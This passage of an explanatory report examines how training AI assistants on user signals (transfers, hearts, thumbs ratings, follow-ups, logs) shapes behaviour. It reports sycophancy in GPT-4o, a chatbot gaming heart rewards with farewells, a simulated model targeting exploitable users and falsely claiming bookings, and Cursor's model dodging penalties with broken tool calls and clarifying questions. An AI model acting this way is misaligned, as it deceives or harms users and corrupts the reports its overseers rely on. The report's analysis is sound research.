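| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the prompt gave an accuracy of 100%. These thresholds are rough because several models did not respond smoothly to changes in the stated accuracy.

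A model's size did not predict its threshold for escalating. OpenAI's smaller model escalated far more readily than its larger one, while the smaller Qwen model escalated less readily than the larger. A company could therefore change its containment rate considerably by switching to another model from the same family. It might credit the new model with solving more cases when the model only escalated less readily.

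DiSorbo and Ju also removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Average estimates were a poor guide to individual conditions. GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

Prompts changed the decisions, though not always by much. In one test, an error cost four times as much as a transfer, so the correct threshold was 75%. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 62% of the time with the ordinary prompt, 64% when the prompt stated the costs, 62% with extended reasoning alone, and 79% with both. GPT-5-mini rose from 65% to 76% with the costs alone, and to 87% with the costs and more reasoning.

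Fine-tuning had a larger effect. DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of a transfer. The model then made the right choice at least 98% of the time on all four tasks, including film preferences, which they had left out of the training.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn to follow a threshold, but much weaker evidence that it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, because the prompt supplied that information. When DiSorbo and Ju left out the accuracy figure, the trained model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. On the two tasks they checked, it made the right choice about 84% of the time overall, but only 48–68% of the time when an error counted as four times as bad as a transfer. A support assistant isn't given an accuracy figure, so it would have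 to estimate its own chance of being right.

The fine-tuned model followed the cost ratio in its prompt, for ratios from 2 to 50. If the true ratio is 10 but a company gives it 2, such a model will use a threshold of 0.5.

In Shaikh's method, a model estimates its chance of success after each step of writing an answer and hands over when the estimate falls below a threshold. Waiting can be worthwhile because the next step may show whether the work is going well. Shaikh proves that the extra cost, compared with a perfectly informed policy, is limited by how well calibrated the estimates are, and argues that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule. In a first test with coding models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the method did better at the same cost than waiting for a complete answer before deciding whether to hand over. Two of the three predictions Shaikh registered in advance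 held, including this one.

The model learns to make these estimates from past attempts labelled as successes or failures. If a support company labelled every conversation that wasn't transferred to a human as a success, the model would learn to estimate the chance of avoiding a transfer accurately, even though that is the wrong probability to measure.

### Late transfers at Alibaba

Both models assign the same penalty to a transfer whenever it happens. In customer service, a late transfer may be worse than an early one, because the customer may be angry by then. The field experiment by Wang and colleagues at Alibaba provides some evidence for this.

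The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August 2024, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to use an AI assistant for standard requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. A worker supervised each of the assistant's chats and could take over at any time, and monitoring software also transferred chats that seemed likely to fail. The experiment tested the effects of using a supervised assistant, not of training one on escalations, so it provides no direct evidence about what an assistant would learn if it were rewarded for avoiding transfers.

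For standard requests, chats became 16.8% shorter, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The rate of repeat contact about the same issue within seven days did not change detectably. Whether a company judged the assistant a success would therefore have depended on which measure it used.

Workers who had the assistant did slightly better on the other chats, finishing them 1.8% faster and receiving ratings 0.09 points higher. They also switched away from these chats less often, which suggests that the assistant had freed some of their attention. This supports the case for containing simple requests, since customers who need a human may get better service.

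Wang and colleagues then divided the assistant's 11,069 chats into four groups, according to whether and why a human took over. They compared each chat with a similar one that a worker had handled alone.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Recontact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software transferred a request beyond the assistant's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
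| Supervisor took over first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| Software transferred a frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

A containment reward would count the first group as successes and the second as failures. Yet customers in the second group rated the service about as highly as those in similar chats with workers, while ratings in the first group were 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the assistant's style of communication, because customers were no more likely to make contact again. That may be right, but customers who gave up wouldn't have made contact again either. Also, customers rated only 17% of the chats in the experiment.

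Transfers of frustrated customers had the worst results, and they tended to come late in the chat. Workers replied more slowly, sent fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions than they did after other transfers, although they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little hope of rescuing these chats and made less effort. Workers' pay for standard requests depended on the number of chats, without the quality bonus that applied to other work. This may have discouraged effort in general, but it doesn't explain why workers tried less hard with frustrated customers.

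When supervisors took over earlier, before the software intervened, ratings still fell, but by less. Recontact may also have fallen, although the evidence is weak (p < 0.1).

The comparison between groups is less reliable than the experiment as a whole, because Alibaba did not assign transfers at random. Wang and colleagues matched chats on twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker, but some customers may have had unusually difficult problems that would have frustrated them with any worker. Such problems could explain both the late transfers and the poor results. If delay does cause some of the harm, a containment reward could do damage even when the customer eventually reaches a human, because an assistant trained to postpone transfers would turn early ones, which workers can often rescue, into late ones.

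### Customers who cannot reach a human

Regulators have treated poor access to humans mainly as a consumer problem, whatever its cause. In *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that bank chatbots could trap customers in loops of repetitive, unhelpful answers with no way to reach an employee. The report documents a harm that rewarding chatbots for avoiding transfers could make worse, but it does not attribute that harm to training.

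A company can also misread a fall in calls. In July 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime to answer them. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and admitted that the jobs had not been redundant. It had overestimated how far the bot could replace its staff, but nothing in the episode suggests that it had trained the bot to avoid transfers.

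New York City proposed rules on automated customer service on 20 October 2026. They would apply to any company that does business in the city and cover old-fashioned phone menus as well as AI. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that companies would have to disclose that a system is automated and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner". Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 from the third violation onward. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November.

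Brinsa explains that under the draft, the city would presume a company was breaking the rules if its automated system offered no route to a human, but the company could try to rebut this. An acceptable route would take a single step, such as pressing 0, and give an estimate of the wait. The draft does not guarantee an immediate conversation with a person, and the company could offer an alternative, such as a callback, when nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long.

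At least once a year, companies would also have to compile the number of automated interactions resolved without a transfer and the number involving a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure is a useful check on the first, because repeated failed attempts would raise it. But as Brinsa notes, it misses customers who give up for good. It would also miss a customer who waits a week for a promised refund before returning. The first figure will include many failures if companies are allowed to count a customer's silence as resolution.

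From 1 January 2027, people in California will have a right to speak to a human customer service agent, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes an Ars Technica report. The company must meet the request within 15 minutes or schedule the conversation within one business day. This would make it harder for a company to benefit from an assistant that ignores requests for a human. But the time limit starts only when the customer asks, so an assistant could still raise its containment rate by persuading customers not to ask.

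## Training on reactions, ratings and follow-up messages

A customer who asks for a human gives the company clearer evidence than one who leaves without saying anything. Users also choose to send hearts, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and follow-up messages. If the broadband customer clicks thumbs-down on the advice to restart the router, the company learns that something displeased them, but it needs a message such as "the light is still red" to learn that restarting didn't fix the problem.

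Such signals are scarce, though. Han and colleagues found that users of Meta's AI chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand. Written praise is rare too. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Praise made up 1.25% of the messages, while 26.5% were new attempts at a request with a correction, clarification or other feedback.

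The few users who react may not be typical. Suppose 5% of users put hearts on 2% of the messages they receive, and the rest never use them. If all users receive the same number of messages, one message in a thousand gets a heart, as at Meta, but training on hearts follows the tastes of only that 5%.

Reactions also come more from some kinds of conversation than others. At Meta, hearts clustered in chats about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, by Liu, Zhang and Choi, compared requests that led to praise with random requests from WildChat and from LMSYS, a set of chats in which people were mostly testing models. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic. When the researchers read some of them, they found that users often praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused. Training that rewards praise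 would therefore also reward going along with such requests.

### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly because the people who sent them tended to come back. When the share of messages with a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% higher for thumbs-up. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot that first day, but people who already liked it may have been more likely both to send hearts and to return.

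Researchers trained a reward model on a million responses, a tenth of which had received a heart from users. The model used up to ten earlier turns to predict the chance that a response would receive a heart. On new conversations, it ranked a response with a heart above one without 85% of the time, but it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave some justified refusals low scores, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering such cases out of the training data made little difference.

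The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three were trained with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both based on the judgements of paid annotators. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
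| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A rise of 28% means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Han and colleagues give a range of roughly 19% to 37% for the aggressive version's rise and 1% to 19% for the moderate one's. They calculated these ranges as if every prompt were independent, but Meta assigned whole users to each version, and a user who sends one heart is probably more likely to send another. The true ranges are therefore likely to be wider, and the moderate version's gain could be due to chance.

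Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. The differences in points are more informative than these percentages, which mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. If the score works like that of the usual reward model for comparisons, a loss of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. They would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time.

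Real users sent more hearts, but the increase was smaller than the reward model predicted. Its average predictions rose by about 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. However, a version can earn more hearts while annotators find it less helpful. Han and colleagues suggest that training can only improve so much at once, so any weight on hearts leaves less for everything else. They would have needed another version that replaced hearts with a different third reward of the same weight to find out how much of the loss in helpfulness was specific to hearts.

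### Why hearts taught the chatbot to say goodbye

In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because users often send one as they leave. A user who has got what they wanted and is in a good mood may say goodbye, get a friendly farewell in return and put a heart on it. Both the farewell and the heart happen because the user is ready to leave.

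A reward model trained on these records learns to associate farewells with heart reactions. In an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law, the chatbot can then raise its score by adding a farewell to any message, whether or not the user is ready to leave.

In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a user greeted the chatbot, and a high-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version kept saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts ended messages with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

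However, the farewells explain little of the gain in hearts. Messages containing "bye" became 2.1 percentage points more common in the aggressive version. Even if each extra message was twice as likely as an average one to receive a heart, hearts would have risen by only about 2%. Farewells without the word "bye" would add something, but most of the gain probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed. If Meta had blocked the word, most of the changes from training on hearts would have remained.

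A moderate weight did not prevent reward hacking. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because only that version repeated its farewells absurdly. But "bye" also became nearly three times as common in the moderate version, which had about three-fifths of the aggressive version's increase in goodbyes and about a third of its increase in hearts.

Nie and colleagues later found the same bias toward ending conversations in thumbs-up ratings. Labels based on whether the user continues the conversation create the opposite incentive. A company could therefore train a chatbot to prolong conversations or to cut them short, depending on which signal it picked.

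### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, fuelled their anger or urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

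OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, dated 2 May, OpenAI says it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including to the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

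Giving user ratings more weight could change which reply training favours, even if every score stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings put the flattering reply two points ahead. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the candid reply leads by 0.4 points. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

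OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

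The A/B test was a weak check on this reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, so if users' approval had misled the training, more of the same approval was unlikely to reveal the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that people in the test were also more likely to return each day if they had the sycophantic version, although return visits may be a better signal than long sessions.

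OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that trained the same model with and without the thumbs reward. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams inside the company concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their conclusion supports OpenAI's public explanation, but both come from the same company.

GPT-4o's sycophancy may have had other causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI staff also blamed a system message, the standing instructions given to the model, for unintended effects. Users' feedback had also shaped GPT-4o before April. Schechner and colleagues report in the *Wall Street Journal* (reproduced in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*) that OpenAI had trained the model on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions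 of times a day. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The new reward based on thumbs ratings may well have made the problem worse, but it cannot explain sycophancy that predated it.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The company told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence.

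OpenAI still had commercial reasons to respond to user feedback. When it replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In a memo that December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, and that by then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day.

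Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. It is disputed how far the chatbot caused these crises, and the cases do not show how much training on feedback contributed. But they raise the possibility that a model can please most users while seriously harming a few.

### Manipulating the users who reward it

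Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation how training on approval could teach a model to single out such users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then used the new model to generate the next round of conversations. Their training method, KTO, needs only separate examples of good and bad answers, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because users seldom rate two answers to the same message.

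In one of the four settings, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. In another, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. The third involved advice on a risky decision, and the fourth involved political questions.

When every simulated user rewarded bad conduct, the model learned it within a few rounds. The therapy assistant encouraged drug use and violence. The booking assistant claimed to have made bookings it had not made, or tried to talk users out of the trip. These users could not reward honesty because they could not tell whether the assistant was being honest. Kongsilp's airline customers had the same problem and thanked an assistant that had failed to cancel their flights.

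Because not everyone in therapy wants encouragement to do harm, Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapist's users easy to exploit and described the rest as independent people who gave harmful advice low ratings. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them to do harm, while it gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The model also learned to target these users when the background did not directly describe them as gullible.

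Training on user approval rewards this split. Suppose 2% of users are exploitable and approve only of harmful advice, while the rest approve only of sound advice. A model that always gives sound advice would please 98% of users, and one that always gives harmful advice would please 2%. A model that can tell the groups apart and advise each accordingly would please everyone. Its average approval would be only two percentage points higher than that of the model that always gives sound advice, and a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find, on average, two containing harmful advice.

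Williams and colleagues tried two main defences:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful conduct in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering with another model.** They had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. This often helped, but none of the versions they tried worked best throughout. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter did remove much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful habits from the borderline cases that remained.

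The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the differences disappeared. The researchers also let one model write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, so a reader would not usually have found an admission of bad intent.

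These results depend on the simulation. In three of the four settings, the same kind of small model both played the assistant and rated it, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one setting, advice on risky decisions, was unrealistic. They found similar harm with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but did not test real users. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model to identify and exploit a small group of users whose feedback rewards harm, but it cannot show how large that group is among real users or how often a commercial model would learn to identify it.

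Later evidence is consistent with parts of the result. The GPT-4o update showed that a widely used model could become sycophantic after OpenAI gave users' approval more influence in training, although the company's accounts do not suggest that the model targeted particular users. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that ordinary users could make a model spread false information to others with only a small amount of malicious feedback. Those users were exploiting the training, unlike the users in Williams and colleagues' experiment, whom the model learned to exploit. Researchers are still working on how to detect the targeting itself, the subject of *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026).

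### Learning from what users write next

The company can learn what to change from a follow-up message, whereas a thumbs-down shows only that something was wrong. If the broadband customer writes "I've already restarted it twice", an engineer can use that message to write a better first answer and train the assistant on that answer.

The first difficulty is recognising feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, then asked GPT-4o-mini to do the same. About four in ten of the messages the model marked as feedback were not, and it missed almost two-thirds of the real feedback. Some of the labelling was hard for people too, but two human annotators agreed with each other fairly well.

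The team then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. One method used only whether the feedback was positive or negative, raising the probability of replies that drew praise and lowering the probability of replies that drew complaints. In the other methods, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, and the team trained the models to imitate the new answers. GPT-4o-mini saw the user's complaint in only one of these methods. The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench consists of 80 short, two-part questions, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users.

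| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Direction of feedback only | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

The direction of the feedback helped Mistral a good deal but did almost nothing for Vicuna on MT-Bench and slightly lowered its score on WildBench. Both models gained more on both tests from imitating answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the complaint. Much of the improvement therefore came from copying a stronger model rather than from anything users had said.

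Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint improved results on the easy questions and made them worse on the hard ones. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that follow-ups often contain wishes missing from the original request. Suppose a customer asks what the red light means, receives a correct one-line answer and then asks for more detail. If the company trains the assistant to give the longer answer to the original question, the assistant may start giving long answers to customers who wanted one line. This would do the most damage when a request already states exactly what the user wants, as many in WildBench do.

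A comparison of the new answers supports this explanation. In the LMSYS data, a reward model scored the answer written with the complaint above the one written without it 48% of the time when it was given the user's follow-up, but 19% of the time when it was given only the original request. An answer that fits the user's later message can be a poor response to the conversation before it.

### A more successful design

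Jin and colleagues got much better results from similar conversations. When a user's follow-up contained feedback, they had the model use it to rewrite its earlier answer. They also summarised each user's preferences from past conversations, such as a liking for short answers or statistics, and gave the model this summary during training.

They used *direct preference optimisation* to train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original answer. Let Δ be the rise in the rewrite's log probability since the start of training, minus the rise in the original's. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β sets how strongly the penalty responds to Δ. The penalty starts at 0.69, because Δ is zero, and falls as the model favours the rewrite more. Unlike plain imitation, this method also trains the model away from the original answer.

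Jin and colleagues tested the trained model on later conversations with users whose earlier chats had supplied the summaries. OpenAI's o3 model judged how each user would compare the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won 32.5% of these comparisons, and the trained model won 52%. Ten human participants preferred the trained model to the starting model in 72.6% of comparisons.

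Most of that gain did not depend on what users had written. A version trained on answers that the model had rewritten without seeing the feedback won 46.3%. The version that used feedback beat it by only 0.5 and 1.2 points on two standard benchmarks. Users' comments therefore mainly helped the model give particular users what they wanted.

The designs differ in several ways that could explain why one succeeded more clearly than the other.

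| | Liu and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the new answer | A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini | The model that is being trained |
| How the model learns | It imitates the new answer | It learns to prefer the new answer to the old one |
| Check on the new answers | No quality filter reported | A reward model discards rewrites that score below the original, and a second filter removes low-quality examples |
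| Knowledge of the user | The current exchange | A summary of past conversations as well |
| Main test | General benchmarks | Later conversations, judged from the user's point of view |

The filter seems to matter most. With it, Jin and colleagues' method improved results by 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 points on the standard benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. Learning from pairs also worked better than imitation in their experiments. They did not separately test every other difference from Liu and colleagues' design, so some of those may matter too.

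This success only partly supports trusting users, because a user's comment suggests a change, but a reward model trained on other people's preferences determines whether the change counts as an improvement. At Meta and OpenAI, users' approval was itself part of the reward. An assistant trained by Jin and colleagues' method is not directly rewarded for coaxing praise from a user, though it could still learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

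Jin and colleagues also tested feedback on reasoning, and average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. In that test, simulated users pointed out wrong steps in solutions to mathematics problems, using locations that human experts had labelled. Their feedback was therefore far more reliable than a typical customer's. If a customer wrongly insists that the fault is in the street, an assistant that learns to agree will repeat the mistake.

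All of these conversations came from a fixed collection, so the experiments did not test what happens when a company retrains its assistant on each new round of follow-ups. Jin and colleagues expect such repeated retraining to bring larger gains. It could also leave a growing number of bad replies uncorrected, because the method can correct a reply only if the user writes back. If a new version of the broadband assistant gave advice that made more customers give up without replying, the company would collect fewer corrections to that advice.

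## Loopholes left by logging and labelling

Suppose the broadband company trains its assistant on an automatic test of each customer's line after the chat, which is a better signal than anything customers write. The company must still decide which chats to log, which to discard, how long to wait for a result and which of the assistant's replies to credit. Any of these decisions can give the assistant a way to raise its reward without restoring a connection.

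### What the log leaves out

Logs can record a successful chat as abandoned. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2026) describes how this happens at Adobe Express, a design tool with a chat assistant. If a user leaves the chat and then exports the finished design, the software logs the export under a new session. The chat then counts as abandoned, although an export is one of the clearest signs that the user got what they wanted. This inflates the chat's abandonment rate of 59.5%, but the paper does not estimate by how much.

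The choice of events matters even more. The share of chats with a "meaningful action" ranged from 7.6% to 40.5%, depending on which actions counted. Adobe's rates for abandonment and meaningful action add up to 100%, so the narrowest definition would presumably put abandonment at 92.4%, with no change in the assistant. Liang and colleagues studied measurement and do not say that Adobe trains on these rates. If it did, a design that the user exported straight away could count against the assistant.

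Sometimes a log cannot contain the behaviour that a label depends on. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether users write again after a chatbot's first answer. In one public collection, every conversation with OpenAI's o1-mini ended after that answer, so Kireyev left the model out. A company that automatically labelled an answer a failure when the user didn't write again would have marked every o1-mini answer in that collection as a failure.

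### Discarded attempts at Cursor

Jackson and colleagues' March 2026 account of live training at Cursor describes two loopholes that the company's engineers found. Composer, Cursor's coding model, calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. The first loophole arose because Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those calls never earned a negative reward.

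If an attempt earns +1 for success and −1 for failure, a 30% chance of success gives an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A discarded attempt earns 0, so the model does better by making the broken call and having the attempt discarded. The same is true of any task on which the model fails more than half the time, because an attempt with success probability p earns 2p − 1 on average.

The measured success rate also rises as users get less help. Say the model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. If it attempts everything, it solves 60% of tasks. If it breaks off every hard task and those tasks aren't scored, its measured success rate rises to 90%, but it solves only 45% of all tasks.

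Cursor fixed the loophole by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than any attempt with some chance of success.

### Why unscored outputs spread

The broken calls became more common, even though training never rewarded them, because a model's probabilities must add up to one. The model calculates these probabilities from internal scores. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a penalty lowers the score of the output the model produced and raises the score of every alternative in proportion to that alternative's current probability.

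Suppose the model attempts a hard task 98% of the time and makes a broken call 2% of the time. Attempts receive an average reward of −0.4, and broken calls cause no update. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with a learning rate of 1, the average update raises the log odds of a broken call by 0.8 times the product of the two probabilities. Broken calls take about 33 updates to go from 2% to 4%, but only about 40 more to reach 50%. The loophole could therefore be almost invisible for a long time and then spread quickly.

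*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that when training penalises one option, the most probable alternative gets the largest boost in probability. A rare broken call therefore gains little while more likely options remain. But training also penalises those options whenever they fail, and it never penalises the broken call.

Penalties can work well when every output gets a score. Zhu and colleagues trained a mathematics model only by penalising wrong answers, and its first-try accuracy on a standard test rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. The training shifted probability from wrong answers to other plausible answers, many of them correct.

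A similar problem arises when a company trains on an old log without showing users anything new. A common method estimates how a new policy would have done by multiplying each logged result by a weight, which is the new policy's probability of giving the logged reply divided by the old policy's. Suppose each failure scores 1 and each success scores 0, so lower is better. A policy that never gives any of the logged replies has a weight of zero in every chat, so its estimated score is zero, the best possible.

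Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this *propensity overfitting*. Because the weights should average one, they divide the estimate by the actual average. The estimate for the policy that avoids the logged actions is then undefined (zero divided by zero), which is correct because the log contains no evidence about that policy.

### An experiment with unfinished answers

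Cursor did not publish a controlled comparison of training with and without the discarded examples. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one for a related problem. Skywork's engineers trained a model on mathematics questions with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. Answers that hit the limit ended before giving a result, and the engineers worried that scoring them as wrong would unfairly penalise good reasoning.

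When the engineers left unfinished answers out of training, accuracy rose among finished answers but fell across all answers, and a growing share of answers hit the limit. The report says this appears to be a form of reward hacking. When they scored unfinished answers as failures instead, overall accuracy rose and fewer answers hit the limit.

They also tried a compromise, which shows how much the details matter. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to one question: five correct, five wrong and six unfinished. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and all others get 0. Leaving aside a scaling step, training makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward minus an average.

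| Treatment of unfinished answers | Average | Push on each correct answer | Push on each wrong answer | Push on each unfinished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out entirely | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | none |
| Included in the average only | 0.31 | +0.69 | −0.31 | none |
| Scored as failures | 0.31 | +0.69 | −0.31 | −0.31 |

In the first row, the pushes on finished answers cancel out, so training doesn't favour finishing. In the second, they add up to +1.9, so finishing becomes more likely even though training never directly penalises an unfinished answer. This compromise produced results between those of the other two methods.

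The table also shows that hard tasks no longer push the model towards broken calls in the simple way described earlier if training subtracts the average reward of scored attempts at the same task. Skywork's unfinished answers still became more common, perhaps because longer answers were more often correct and nothing penalised those that exceeded the length limit. A company that trains on live users can rarely compare attempts at the same task, because each user normally sees only one reply to a message.

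Leaving answers out did not damage the Skywork model's underlying ability. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, all three versions were equally accurate, but the version trained with penalties needed fewer tokens.

Other experiments had mixed results from excluding unfinished answers. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, also found that answers grew towards the length limit faster when training ignored more of the unfinished ones. However, they got their best final results by ignoring a random portion of the unfinished answers that were not repetitive. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that leaving out unfinished answers worked best early in training but not in the last stage, which had the longest limit. In a case from *What Broke & Why* (2026), so many answers hit the limit that excluding them removed most of the training data and learning stalled.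 Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company saw no benefit in small tests from excluding over-long attempts and now keeps them in the training data.

Some exclusions are necessary. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, recommends reporting a failed software installation as a setup error, because a score of zero would penalise the model for something it did not do. An exclusion is much safer if the assistant cannot cause it. A support company could reasonably discard chats during a power cut at its data centre, but it should be wary of discarding chats in which the assistant sent a malformed request to the billing system.

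### Questions in place of edits

Through the second loophole in Cursor's training, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. The engineers noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward to keep the rate stable.

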